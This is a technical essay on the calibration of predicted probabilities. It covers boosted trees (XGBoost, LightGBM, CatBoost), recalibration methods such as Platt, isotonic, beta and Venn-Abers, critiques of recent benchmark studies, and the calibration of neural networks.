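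**Depth.** XGBoost's default maximum depth is 6, which allows up to 64 leaves per tree. Deeper trees let the model represent interactions between features, which the previous section showed may be necessary for calibration. But they also divide the same training cases among more leaves, so the outcome frequency in each leaf is noisier.

**The split penalty (γ).** In the first round, separating the one negative from the nine positives has a gain of 0.93 before subtracting γ. Setting γ to 1 would therefore prevent the split, but the default is 0.

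**Minimum leaf size.** According to its documentation, XGBoost stops splitting when a leaf's total instance weight, rather than its number of cases, would fall below a minimum, which is 1 by default. For log loss, that weight is Σp(1 − p), where p is each case's predicted probability. A single case predicted at 50% has a weight of 0.25, so the default also blocks the split that would isolate the negative case.

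The weight shrinks as predictions become more confident, which makes the limit stricter where small leaves are most dangerous. At the default setting, nine cases can form their own leaf only while their prediction is below about 87%. The ten cases in the table can do so up to about 89%, which they would reach just before the twentieth round. After that, the algorithm can raise their predictions only as part of a larger leaf. At a prediction of 1%, a leaf needs at least 102 cases.

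Raising the leaf penalty λ shortens the steps of small leaves much more than those of large ones. With λ = 1, the first step of the ten-case leaf is 29% shorter than without the penalty. For a leaf with 1,000 cases, 900 of them positive, the step is only 0.4% shorter. But the penalty applies to each tree's contribution, not to their sum. A leaf's step is zero only when its residuals add up to zero, so the ten-case leaf still settles at 90% for any λ. Class weights do change where it settles. The penalty therefore protects calibration only if boosting stops early enough.

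**Row and column sampling.** Row sampling trains each tree on a random share of the cases. If each tree gets half of the ten cases, the negative one is missing half the time, but the average step is still zero when the prediction is 90%. Row sampling helps because a split that exploits a chance pattern in one half of the data is less likely to reappear when the next tree is trained on a different half. Column sampling leaves some features out of each tree's training data. Chen and Guestrin report, citing user feedback, that it prevents overfitting even better than row sampling.

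**Early stopping** ends training when the loss on held-out data stops falling, so it uses information that the training data lack. For the ten-case leaf alone, training would stop after about six rounds. But all leaves must stop at the same round. If the 1,000-case leaf has a true rate of 90%, its prediction after six rounds is only 84.6%, so it needs more rounds. By the twentieth round, the large leaf's prediction is almost exactly right, but the small leaf's is nine points too high. Early stopping selects the round with the lowest average held-out loss, so predictions can remain underconfident in some regions of the data when they are already overconfident in others.

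The CatBoost library offers **ordered boosting** to deal with a bias in the residuals. After ten rounds, the example's ten training cases have a prediction of 85% and an average residual of +0.05, so the next tree raises the prediction. New cases of the same kind would have an average residual of −0.05. Such gaps arise partly because the model computes residuals from labels it has already been fitted to. Ordered boosting puts the training cases in random order and computes each case's residual using a model fitted only to the cases before it, so a case's own label can't influence the prediction used to compute its residual. Ordered boosting can't correct for a lucky draw of nine positives out of ten, so it's still necessary to limit the leaves and the rounds.

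### What the 2005 studies found about boosted trees

Much of boosted trees' reputation for poor calibration comes from two 2005 papers that mainly studied a different loss. In *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning*, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) compared ten learning methods on eight two-class problems. They trained every model on 4,000 cases, fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression on another 1,000, and measured the results on test sets of 4,366 to 35,222 cases.

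Boosted trees rarely predicted anything near 0 or 1. On seven of the eight problems, their reliability diagrams were S-shaped, with observed frequencies more extreme than the predictions at both ends. The eighth was an exception only because its best model had stopped after four rounds of boosting. With more rounds, it showed the same shape. Recalibration greatly improved these models, and afterwards they gave the best probabilities of all ten methods.

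The boosting algorithm was AdaBoost, which minimises the exponential loss exp(−yF), with y coded as +1 or −1. Each tree votes +1 or −1, and F is the weighted sum of the votes. If y is +1 with probability q, the expected loss is lowest when F is half the logit of q, so the matching probability is σ(2F). For example, if q is 90%, the best F is 1.10, which would give only 75% if read as an ordinary logit.

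For their uncorrected predictions, the studies used the weighted share of trees that voted for the positive class instead of either of these conversions. This share has no fixed relation to a probability. For example, if the trees' weights add up to 5 and the positive votes outweigh the negative ones by 1, the vote share is 60%, but σ(2F) is 88%. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana also note that AdaBoost tends to trade some of its margin on easy cases for more margin on cases near the boundary, which moves the vote shares of the easy cases towards 50%.

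Their other paper of that year, *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (posted online in 2012), separates these effects. It compares full decision trees with stumps (trees with a single split) on the same eight problems. It also tests recalibrating the vote share, applying the formula σ(2F), which it calls logistic correction, and using a variant of AdaBoost that minimises log loss directly. The table gives the average log loss on the test sets, evidently in bits, so the values are not comparable with the log losses above.

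| Method | Boosted stumps | Boosted full trees |
|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost, vote share | 0.607 | 0.484 |
| AdaBoost, vote share after Platt scaling | 0.464 | 0.380 |
| AdaBoost, vote share after isotonic regression | 0.466 | 0.381 |
| AdaBoost, σ(2F) | 0.469 | 0.560 |
| Boosting on log loss | 0.491 | 0.499 |

For stumps, the formula alone did almost as well as a fitted correction, so most of the miscalibration came from treating the vote share as a probability. Boosting on log loss was somewhat worse but far better than the raw vote share.

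Full trees, by contrast, could separate the two classes in the training data completely, and both σ(2F) and boosting on log loss then pushed predictions towards 0 and 1. This is the pure-leaf problem from the worked example. It occurred even though the paper used the best result from ten styles of tree and a range of 2 to 2,048 rounds. The paper doesn't describe a learning rate, and most current boosting models use much shallower trees.

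The S-shaped distortion therefore doesn't carry over to boosting on log loss, which outputs σ(F) rather than a vote share. When a log-loss model overfits, its predictions are too extreme and need pulling back towards 50%, whereas AdaBoost's vote shares needed stretching away from it. Platt scaling worked on the vote shares because its curve has the same S shape as their distortion. Applying the same curve to a log-loss model's probabilities would stretch predictions that may already be correct or too extreme.

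### XGBoost compared with known true probabilities

In *Post-Calibration Techniques*, Charpentier, Fernandes Machado and colleagues (2024) examined XGBoost before and after recalibration on simulated data, where the true probability of each case is known, unlike in real datasets. The full results are in the chapter *Extreme Gradient Boosting* of their online notebook.

The simulations generated data in four ways. In the first, the true logit is a weighted sum of two features. The second cubes the probabilities from the first, which makes positives rarer. The third has ten features, half of them categorical, and the fourth includes a squared term and an interaction. Each version was run with 0, 10, 50 or 100 additional features of pure noise, making sixteen scenarios, each repeated 100 times. Every repetition used separate sets of 10,000 cases for training, validation, calibration and testing.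 The models minimised log loss with trees of depth 2, 4 or 6 and a learning rate of 0.3, and their predictions were measured after every round from the second to the 400th.

The table shows two of the sixteen scenarios. Each cell gives the Brier score and then the ICI on test data. The "best-ranking" model is the combination of depth and rounds that most often ranked a positive validation case above a negative one. The models with 2 and 400 rounds have trees of depth 2.

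| Data and model | No recalibration | Platt scaling on probabilities | Beta calibration | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First type, 100 noise features: 2 rounds | 0.231 / 0.115 | 0.214 / 0.012 | 0.214 / 0.011 | 0.214 / 0.011 |
| Best-ranking | 0.201 / 0.016 | 0.201 / 0.018 | 0.201 / 0.012 | 0.201 / 0.011 |
| 400 rounds | 0.214 / 0.051 | 0.212 / 0.017 | 0.211 / 0.010 | 0.212 / 0.011 |
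| Rarer positives, no noise features: 2 rounds | 0.192 / 0.226 | 0.131 / 0.035 | 0.131 / 0.028 | 0.130 / 0.009 |
| Best-ranking | 0.118 / 0.010 | 0.120 / 0.038 | 0.118 / 0.009 | 0.118 / 0.009 |
| 400 rounds | 0.123 / 0.016 | 0.124 / 0.042 | 0.122 / 0.010 | 0.122 / 0.009 |

The models follow the same course as the ten-case leaf. They are badly calibrated after two rounds, become nearly calibrated, and are worse again after 400 rounds. The error after two rounds is largest where positives are rare, as expected if the predictions start near 50%. Noise features make late overfitting worse because the trees have more chance patterns to split on. On the first type of data, the ICI after 400 rounds rises from 0.026 with no noise features to 0.040 with ten and 0.051 with a hundred.

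An ICI of about 0.01 here does not indicate miscalibration, because the notebook's code adds a random amount between 0 and 0.01 to each prediction before computing the index. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ICI of about 0.005, plus sampling error. By this standard, the best-ranking models had little or no miscalibration to correct, and neither beta calibration nor isotonic regression changed their Brier scores by more than 0.001 in any scenario.

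Platt scaling made predictions worse on the data with rarer positives, raising the best-ranking model's ICI from 0.010 to 0.038 and its Brier score from 0.118 to 0.120. The code fits the curve to probabilities rather than logits, so it cannot leave a calibrated model's predictions unchanged. Too little data is unlikely to be the cause, since there were 10,000 calibration cases.

Recalibration improved the models whose boosting was stopped too early or too late, but they remained worse than the well-tuned ones. On the first type of data with 100 noise features, the model boosted for 400 rounds had a Brier score 0.013 worse than that of the best-ranking model. Beta calibration reduced this gap by only 0.003. The rest was refinement error, because the model had learned noise that no function of its predictions could remove. A developer who finds that recalibration greatly improves a boosted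 model may therefore gain more by retuning it.

Charpentier and colleagues also emphasise that recalibration could move the histogram of predictions further from the histogram of true probabilities, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the best-ranking model on the first type of data without noise features, the divergence was 0.05 before recalibration and 0.30 after isotonic regression. This is limited evidence of harm. Isotonic regression gives many cases the same value, which makes the histogram lumpy, but the Brier score stayed at 0.201. The divergence also does not depend on which case receives which probability, so a model could match the histogram while giving high risks to the wrong patients.

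The simulations favour recalibration by using as many cases for calibration as for training, which few projects can do. They also use only one learning rate, 0.3, and it is easier to overshoot at that rate than at the smaller ones many developers use.

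## Are today's boosting libraries calibrated, and did recalibrating them help?

The simulations of Charpentier and colleagues used artificial data and a single boosting library. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) tested 21 classifiers on real data, including the three major boosting libraries, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (Manokhin, 2026) reports separate results for each library from the same experiment. At default settings, CatBoost was much better calibrated than XGBoost and LightGBM. Recalibration improved the log loss of those two but made CatBoost's worse.

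### How the experiment worked

The data were 30 two-class problems from TabArena-v0.1, a collection that its curators chose from 1,053 datasets used in earlier benchmarks. Manokhin says the 30 problems range from roughly 500 to 50,000 rows. For each problem, Manokhin and Grønhaug split the rows into five folds with the same share of positives in each. They trained every classifier on four folds and tested it on the fifth, using each fold as the test set once, which gave 150 results per classifier.

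Manokhin and Grønhaug did not tune the models' hyperparameters, because they wanted to measure "out-of-box performance". They also gave every model the same minimal preprocessing, which turned categories into integers and missing numbers into zeros. This may have disadvantaged some models, especially neural networks, which usually need rescaled inputs.

To recalibrate a model, they set aside a random part of its training rows as a calibration set, trained the base model on the rest, and fitted the correction on the calibration set. They don't state how large this set was. A 500-row dataset has about 400 training rows, so setting aside a fifth of them would leave 80 rows for fitting the correction, compared with 8,000 for a 50,000-row dataset. Noise in the fitted correction would matter far more with 80 rows than with 8,000.

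They compared Platt scaling, beta calibration, isotonic regression, Venn-Abers prediction and Pearsonify, a Python package that builds intervals around predicted probabilities and can convert each interval into a single value.

### Spiegelhalter's Z

Manokhin judges calibration by a statistic that David Spiegelhalter proposed in 1986. It compares a model's Brier score with the score the model should get if its own probabilities are right. For an outcome y of 0 or 1,

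(y − p)² = (y − p)(1 − 2p) + p(1 − p).

If the model is calibrated, the first term on the right averages zero. The expected Brier score is then the average of p(1 − p), which depends only on the predictions. Z takes the total excess over this value and divides it by its standard deviation:

Z = Σ(y − p)(1 − 2p) / √Σ(1 − 2p)²p(1 − p).

A positive Z means the Brier score is worse than expected if the predicted probabilities were correct, as happens with an overconfident model. Underconfidence gives a negative Z. If the model is calibrated and the test set is large, Z roughly follows the standard normal distribution, so |Z| exceeds 1.96 in about 5% of tests.

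In the twenty forecasts from the first section, the 10% group adds 0.8 to the numerator, the 60% group adds nothing and the 90% group adds 0.4. The denominator is 0.955, so Z = 1.26, which is too small to reject calibration. With ten times as many cases and the same frequencies, Z would be 3.97, which would be stronger evidence of miscalibration even though the model would be no worse calibrated.

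Manokhin prefers Z to ECE mainly because Z needs no bins. He also lists as a limitation that it "primarily tests calibration-in-the-large", meaning whether the average prediction matches the base rate. The formula doesn't support this in general. A test of the average would give every error y − p the same weight, but Z multiplies each error by 1 − 2p, which falls from 1 when p = 0 to 0 when p = 0.5 and −1 when p = 1.

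Suppose a model predicts 20% for 500 cases and 80% for another 500. The table compares Z with a test that weights all errors equally.

| Observed frequencies | What is wrong | Z | Test of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% and 85% | Every prediction is five points too low | 0 | 3.95 |
| 25% and 75% | The model is overconfident at both ends | 3.95 | 0 |

When predictions lie evenly on both sides of 50%, Z detects overconfidence but can completely miss an average prediction that is wrong. Manokhin's description fits datasets with rare positives. If all predictions are below 10%, the weights are all between 0.8 and 1, so Z is close to a test of the average prediction. Z therefore measures different things on different datasets. Overfitted log-loss models are usually overconfident, so Z is a reasonable first check for boosted trees.

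Errors can cancel in either situation. The model that always predicted the base rate had the best average rank on |Z| of all 21 classifiers. The folds had equal shares of positives, so its errors summed to almost exactly zero.

### How well calibrated the libraries were

The first three rows of the table show the base models over the 150 folds. The last row gives the values to expect from a perfectly calibrated model.

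| Model | Folds with Z beyond ±1.96 | Mean Z, ignoring sign | Median Z, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 40.0% | 1.88 | 1.57 |
| LightGBM | 80.7% | 5.61 | 5.15 |
| XGBoost | 96.7% | 8.70 | 9.57 |
| Perfectly calibrated | 5% | 0.80 | 0.67 |

Manokhin classifies CatBoost as well calibrated because its mean |Z| is below 1.96. That standard is too lenient, because 1.96 is the cutoff for a single test, and a calibrated model's |Z| would average 0.80. The test detected miscalibration in CatBoost eight times as often as it would by chance if CatBoost were calibrated.

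The figures don't measure how large the errors were in percentage points. For a given amount of miscalibration, |Z| grows with the square root of the number of test cases, and the test folds ranged from about 100 cases to about 10,000. For a model overconfident by the same amount at 20% and 80%, like the one in the second row of the previous table, a |Z| of 8.70 would mean that predictions were off by 11 points in a fold of 1,000 cases, but by only 3.5 points in a fold of 10,000. CatBoost's 1.88 would mean errors of 2.4 points and less than one point, respectively. Many of CatBoost's flagged folds may therefore have had errors too small to matter in practice.

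Sample size can't explain the differences between the libraries, because all three made predictions for the same test cases. Manokhin and Grønhaug also place CatBoost among the best models on a binned measure related to ECE.

It also predicted better overall. Its log loss, averaged over folds, was the lowest of the three on 28 of the 30 datasets. LightGBM's was lowest on two and XGBoost's on none. These counts are better evidence than the p-values below 10⁻⁹ that Manokhin reports for the same comparisons, because those tests treat the 150 folds as independent when any two folds of a dataset share three quarters of their training rows.

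### Default settings as an explanation

All three libraries minimise log loss on two-class problems by default, so the loss function can't explain the gap. Their other defaults differ considerably. The table is based on CatBoost's *Common parameters* and the XGBoost documentation.

| Default | CatBoost | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Chosen automatically for log loss | 0.3 |
| Maximum depth | 6 | 6 |
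| Splits at each level of a tree | Same condition for every group | Separate condition for each group |
| Leaf penalty λ | 3 | 1 |
| Training rows used | 80% sample, redrawn at each level (on a CPU) | All |
| Choice of splits | Random noise added to the scores | No randomness |

According to CatBoost's *Parameter tuning*, CatBoost sets the learning rate automatically from the dataset's properties and the number of trees, and the result should be close to the best value. XGBoost's default is 0.3, whatever the size of the dataset. At that rate, a model can overshoot the true probability within a few rounds, as the ten-case leaf in the previous section showed.

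Tree shape probably matters too. A default XGBoost tree can apply different tests in different branches, whereas a default CatBoost tree applies the same six tests to every case. This makes it easier for XGBoost to isolate a small group that has many positives by chance. CatBoost also adds noise to its split scores, which should protect against chance patterns in much the same way as its row sampling. Its larger leaf penalty is a weaker explanation, because the penalty only makes a leaf's prediction approach its training frequency more slowly.

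Not every default favours CatBoost. It grows up to 1,000 trees, and for classification it takes ten steps towards the best value of each leaf, whereas standard boosting takes one. It removes the trees added after the best round only if the user supplies validation data. LightGBM, whose |Z| lies between the other two, has long defaulted to a learning rate of 0.1 and up to 31 leaves per tree.

This explanation is an inference, because the experiment changed the library and all its settings together. A direct test would train XGBoost on the same folds with smaller steps and row sampling. Manokhin also reports Z without its sign, so the results table doesn't show whether XGBoost and LightGBM were overconfident or underconfident.

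Results for the study's other boosting programs partly support this. Manokhin ranked all 21 classifiers by |Z| within each fold and averaged the ranks, where 1 is best. The Explainable Boosting Machine, which mostly adds up contributions from individual features, averaged 6.39. Scikit-learn's older boosting program averaged 7.42 and CatBoost 7.93. Scikit-learn's newer, histogram-based program averaged 12.00, LightGBM 13.23 and XGBoost 16.65. Programs that share the basic method of boosting on log loss therefore ranked at nearly opposite ends.

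### What Venn-Abers recalibration did to them

Manokhin gives the most detail for Venn-Abers prediction. The table shows the average change in each measure, with the share of folds that improved in brackets. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so higher is better. For the other measures, lower is better.

| Measure | CatBoost | LightGBM | XGBoost |
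|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | +2.1% (24.0%) | −6.5% (63.3%) | −12.6% (84.7%) |
| Brier score | +2.2% (18.0%) | −1.5% (43.3%) | −5.0% (66.7%) |
| Z, ignoring sign | −32.4% (61.3%) | −77.2% (86.0%) | −85.6% (96.0%) |
| AUC | −0.6% (16.0%) | −0.7% (20.0%) | −0.6% (25.3%) |

XGBoost's mean |Z| fell from 8.70 to 1.26, and the percentages imply values close to 1.3 for the other two. Recalibration therefore left all three about equally well calibrated by this measure. CatBoost had little miscalibration to remove, and its log loss and Brier score got worse even as its |Z| improved, so |Z| alone would have given the false impression that recalibration had helped.

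For XGBoost, the log loss improved by much more than the Brier score. This suggests that many of the errors were confident mistakes, which log loss penalises most. LightGBM's average Brier score improved slightly, but the score got worse in more than half of the folds.

Before recalibration, CatBoost ranked cases better than the other two libraries on 24 of the 30 datasets. Recalibration couldn't close that gap, since it lowered AUC for all three. Manokhin and Grønhaug ask whether a stronger base model, more data or better features might be a better use of the effort.

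### Neural networks and the other classifiers

Manokhin advises against recalibrating a model that ranks well on both AUC and |Z|, and recommends applying Venn-Abers to one that ranks well only on AUC. Five models, including two neural networks, ranked well only on AUC. The table compares Venn-Abers with beta calibration for all five, again with the share of improved folds in brackets.

| Model | Average rank on Z | Log loss after Venn-Abers | Log loss after beta calibration |
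|---|---|---|---|
| TabM | 17.07 | −20.8% (81.3%) | −20.8% (85.3%) |
| XGBoost | 16.65 | −10.8% (84.7%) | −11.2% (87.3%) |
| LightGBM | 13.23 | −6.3% (63.3%) | −7.0% (67.3%) |
| Scikit-learn's histogram boosting | 12.00 | −5.2% (57.3%) | −5.9% (61.3%) |
| ModernNCA | 11.89 | −4.4% (59.3%) | −4.8% (64.0%) |

The two methods performed almost equally well. TabM, a network that imitates an ensemble of smaller ones, gained the most of any model in the table, and ModernNCA, which predicts from similar training cases, gained the least.

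Other networks varied just as much. A standard multilayer network averaged 16.03 on |Z|, and its log loss was often worse than always predicting the base rate. RealMLP, an improved version of such a network, averaged 14.11, and TabTransformer averaged 10.98. TabICL (8.50) and TabPFN (8.57) had the best results. Both are pretrained on other tables and take the user's training rows as input at prediction time. All these networks were untuned and the preprocessing was crude, so the figures are weak evidence of how a carefully trained network would perform.

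The grouping is not very stable across datasets. XGBoost belonged to the same group on 70% of them, but TabM and ModernNCA on only 37% to 40%. A model's average rank is therefore a poor substitute for measuring its calibration on the dataset at hand.

A low |Z| doesn't rule out a benefit from recalibration, either. Manokhin counts linear discriminant analysis, a classical method that separates the classes with a straight boundary, among the well-calibrated models. Yet Manokhin and Grønhaug found that recalibration generally lowered its log loss. Its errors may have varied with the predicted probability in a way that cancelled out in Z but that a fitted function could still correct.

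### Averages over all 21 classifiers

Manokhin and Grønhaug also averaged the effect of each method over every classifier, dataset and fold.

| Method | Average change in log loss | Results with lower log loss | Average change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venn-Abers | −14.17% | 63.2% | −4.14% |
| Beta calibration | −13.7% | 67.1% | −3.91% |
| Platt scaling | −9.75% | 49.8% | Small improvement |
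| Isotonic regression | Slight increase | Not stated | −3.74% |
| Pearsonify | Marked increase | Not stated | Worse |

Platt scaling lowered log loss by almost 10% on average but helped in only half of the cases, so its gains must have been much larger than its losses. This is to be expected, because the sample includes some very poor models. Naive Bayes, nearest neighbours and the standard multilayer network often had a higher log loss than the constant prediction, and recalibration can improve such models a great deal. The averages are therefore a poor guide to how it affects a strong model. By log loss, TabICL, CatBoost and the Explainable Boosting Machine all ranked above their own recalibrated versions, whereas TabPFN did better with beta calibration than without it.

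Isotonic regression improved the average Brier score but not the average log loss. This is expected from a method that can output exactly 0 or 1, although Manokhin and Grønhaug don't investigate the cause. They define Platt scaling as a curve fitted to the classifier's "raw scores", but don't specify whether these were probabilities or logits. If they were probabilities, the resulting distortion may partly explain Platt scaling's poor results.

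Recalibration hardly affected accuracy, with an average gain of at most 0.008%. Venn-Abers more than doubled the processor time needed for predictions, whereas beta calibration barely changed it.

### Fewer training rows or a harmful correction?

In this experiment, a recalibrated model's predictions pass through a fitted function, but the model has also learned from fewer rows than its base model, because some went into the calibration set. Manokhin and Grønhaug acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of these two differences on performance. In a follow-up, Manokhin nonetheless attributes CatBoost's losses to the fitted function alone, on the grounds that it adds noise to an already calibrated model.

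CatBoost's 2.1% could come largely from the missing rows. Some evidence that they mattered comes from AUC. Platt scaling keeps the cases in the same order as long as its slope is positive, so it shouldn't affect AUC, but it lowered AUC more often than it raised it. The smaller training set is the most likely reason. (Venn-Abers can also lower AUC by giving different cases the same value. Manokhin's proof that a non-decreasing correction preserves AUC overlooks such ties.)

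A third version of each model, trained on the reduced set and left uncorrected, would have separated the effect of the correction from the effect of losing training rows. The problem is less serious for XGBoost and LightGBM, because their log loss improved despite the lost rows. The correction itself probably helped them more than the reported figures suggest.

The combined effect matters for a developer who has to take the calibration set out of the training data. A developer who has spare labelled cases, or who uses cross-validation and then trains the final model on all the rows, would avoid most of the loss. The CatBoost results don't show whether recalibration would make predictions worse in that situation.

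### Where the two papers disagree

Manokhin and Grønhaug describe a calibration set held out from the training folds. The follow-up describes the corrections as "trained on the same training fold", which could mean that they were fitted to predictions for rows the model had already learned from, a mistake scikit-learn warns against. The held-out set is more plausible, because Manokhin and Grønhaug report that the recalibrated version of CatBoost often trained faster, having fewer rows to train on. A correction fitted to overconfident training predictions could also hardly have reduced XGBoost's |Z| to 1.26.

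The follow-up also replaces Pearsonify with temperature scaling, which it describes as having the mildest effect of the five methods on well-calibrated models. The original paper contains no results for temperature scaling, so this claim has no visible support. Manokhin himself, writing as valeman, lists Pearsonify again in *The fallacy of predict_proba*.

Some numbers in the follow-up conflict. XGBoost's average log loss improvement from Venn-Abers is 12.6% in one table and 10.8% in another, though both report that 84.7% of folds improved. For LightGBM the figures are 6.5% and 6.3%. The discrepancies don't change the direction of any result, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact percentages.

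### Default models and tuned models

The evidence is fairly strong that recalibration helps default XGBoost and LightGBM on datasets of this size, particularly for XGBoost, which improved in about 85% of folds despite training on less data. For default CatBoost, setting rows aside to fit Venn-Abers usually made predictions worse overall.

In the blog post, Manokhin extends the warning about Platt scaling and isotonic regression to any "well-tuned modern classifier", but the experiment included no tuned classifiers, so it can't support that. Tuning XGBoost's learning rate, depth and number of rounds for log loss might remove most of the miscalibration that Venn-Abers corrected. Simulations by Charpentier and colleagues suggest this, since their best-ranking XGBoost models had almost nothing to gain from beta calibration or isotonic regression. Nobody has reported how much of XGBoost's 12.6%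 would remain after tuning on the 30 real datasets, or whether CatBoost would keep its lead.

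## Are neural networks calibrated?

Neural networks can be well calibrated, overconfident or underconfident, and the usual finding has changed several times since 2005 as training methods changed. The networks that Manokhin and Grønhaug ran on tabular data also varied widely in calibration, but they were untuned. The most detailed evidence comes from image classifiers and language models.

### Well calibrated in 2005, overconfident in 2017

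Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, whose 2005 comparison gave boosted trees a reputation for poor calibration, found that neural networks predicted well-calibrated probabilities without any correction. They had presented the same finding that January, after testing 2,000 models on each of seven problems, using seven learning algorithms with many settings. In that version, neural networks and bagged trees (averages of trees grown on random resamples of the data) seemed the best choices for calibrated probabilities.

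Twelve years later, Guo and colleagues compared a small network of the older kind with a much deeper one on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They used 45,000 images for training. The five-layer LeNet, a 1998 design, had an average confidence close to its accuracy. The 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy. The table shows these two networks and four others, with ECE computed for the top class using 15 bins.

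| Data | Network | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 4.60% | 0.83% |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | ResNet, 152 layers | 0.44% | 0.17% |
| Reuters news articles | Averaging network, 3 layers | 0.85% | 0.91% |

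Guo and colleagues then varied one design choice at a time. ECE rose when they made a ResNet deeper or wider, and when they gave a six-layer network batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered ECE, even well past the strength that gave the best accuracy. They claim only that high capacity and weak regularisation were associated with miscalibration, not that they caused it.

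The Reuters network was already calibrated, and five of the six corrections that Guo and colleagues tried made its ECE worse. Histogram binning roughly doubled it, to 1.75%. The smaller changes may be noise, since the test set had only 2,189 articles. Guo and colleagues mention the data split and the choice of bins as possible causes, and conclude that a network like this may not need recalibration.

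### Newer image networks

By 2021 the most accurate image classifiers no longer followed the pattern of 2017. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues measured the calibration of 180 models from 16 families in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021). On ImageNet, they fitted temperature scaling on 10,000 labelled images and measured the results on another 40,000. Two of the best-calibrated families were the vision transformer (ViT), which treats an image as a sequence of patches, and the MLP-Mixer. Neither uses convolutions, the small sliding filters on which ResNets rely. Both were well calibrated without any correction and remained better calibrated than older networks after temperature scaling.

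Within most families, larger networks were slightly worse calibrated but clearly more accurate. In one pair of ViTs, the smaller model had an ECE of 0.010 and an error rate of 19.4%, while the larger had an ECE of 0.017 and an error rate of 11.8%. Minderer and colleagues calculated the total cost of using each model when the user can refer uncertain cases to a human at a fixed cost. The larger ViT had the lower total cost at every combination of costs and referral rates they tried, so its better accuracy mattered more than its extra calibration error.

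Some newer image networks are underconfident rather than overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three networks published in 2022 and 2023 (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with a ResNet, a ViT and a Swin Transformer. The newer three were more accurate on ImageNet, but their underconfidence made them worse calibrated. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of images and had an ECE of 0.094, while the ViT was right on 81.8% and had an ECE of 0.038. If ConvNeXt was underconfident in every confidence bin, its average confidence was about 77%.

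Temperature scaling greatly reduced ECE for two of the models, to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the ViT. An accuracy-preserving form of isotonic regression and a method based on smooth curves did even better. Temperature scaling hardly changed the Swin Transformer's calibration, so that model probably wasn't uniformly overconfident or underconfident.

These gains depended on the test images resembling the calibration set. When Hekler and colleagues corrupted the images with noise, blur or fog, accuracy fell relative to confidence. This made the older networks more overconfident but brought the newer ones, which had been underconfident, closer to calibration. A temperature fitted to clean images removes that underconfidence in advance, so it can no longer offset the effect of corruption. For EVA, temperature scaling raised ECE by 0.018 at the second-highest level of corruption and by 0.034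 at the highest.

Minderer and colleagues had already seen this behaviour in one family, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, which was strongly underconfident. It was also the only family in their study trained with label smoothing, which sets the training target for the correct class slightly below 100%. They argue that such a network is worse calibrated on clean images because it is biased towards a particular amount of corruption, and that it isn't better calibrated in general. Hekler and colleagues didn't separate the possible causes of their own networks' underconfidence, which include pretraining, heavy augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) and regularisation.

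### Why logits grow after the training data are fitted

The overconfidence of 2017 follows from the shape of log loss. Take a case with two classes, and let m be the logit of the correct class, so that m is positive when the network is right. The log loss for the case is

log(1 + e^(−m)).

This falls whenever m rises, and it never reaches zero. A network can raise m without learning anything new about the case. If the last layer has no constant terms and training doubles its weights, every logit doubles and every predicted class stays the same.

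While the network still misclassifies some training cases, they limit how large its logits grow, because larger logits increase the loss on confident mistakes. Once it classifies every training case correctly, it can keep reducing the log loss by increasing its weights, as a boosted tree can by raising the score of a leaf that contains only positive cases.

Suppose a network classifies all its training cases correctly but only 90% of new cases. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose all its logits have the same size, so it is equally confident whether it is right or wrong.

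| Size of logits | Confidence | Training log loss | Test log loss | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.313 | 0.413 | 0.169 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.127 | 0.327 | 0.019 |
| 2.2 | 90.0% | 0.105 | 0.325 | 0.000 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.049 | 0.349 | 0.053 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.507 | 0.093 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 | 0.800 | 0.100 |

Test accuracy is 90% in every row. Test log loss is lowest when confidence equals that accuracy, but training loss keeps falling as confidence rises further. In the limit, the network has 100% confidence in every prediction, and its ECE equals its 10% error rate.

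Guo and colleagues saw the same divergence in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. At epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), they cut the learning rate tenfold, and the test error and test log loss both dropped immediately. Over the rest of training, the log loss rose again while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. Picking the most accurate version of the network would therefore mean picking an overconfident one.

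This also explains why a single parameter could correct so much of the miscalibration. If the main fault is that all the logits are too large, dividing them by a constant corrects it. In the table, a temperature of about 3.6 turns the last row back into the calibrated one. Guo and colleagues also tried vector scaling, which learns a separate factor for each class, and the factors were almost identical.

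### The gap between training and test behaviour

By 2022 there were published findings that neural networks were calibrated (2005), that they weren't (2017) and that they were again (2021). Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, proposed a single explanation. They start from an inequality that holds for any two numbers:

test ECE ≤ training ECE + |test ECE − training ECE|.

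They then make two empirical claims about networks trained on log loss. The training ECE is close to zero throughout training, even while the network still makes many errors on its training data. And the difference in ECE is no larger than the difference in error rate:

|test ECE − training ECE| ≤ |test error − training error|.

Together these imply that a network's test ECE is at most about the gap between its training and test error. A network with 2% training error and 5% test error should have a test ECE of at most about 0.03.

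Guo and colleagues' 2017 results fit this bound. The CIFAR-100 network whose test error fell to 27% was of a type that had an ECE of 12.7%, which is well within the bound if its training error was near zero. The Reuters and house-number networks had test errors of only 3% and 2%, so the gap between training and test error could only be small, and their low ECEs don't show that their training was better in any other way. Guo and colleagues note that the ratio of ECE to error on these two datasets was similar to the ratio on the others.

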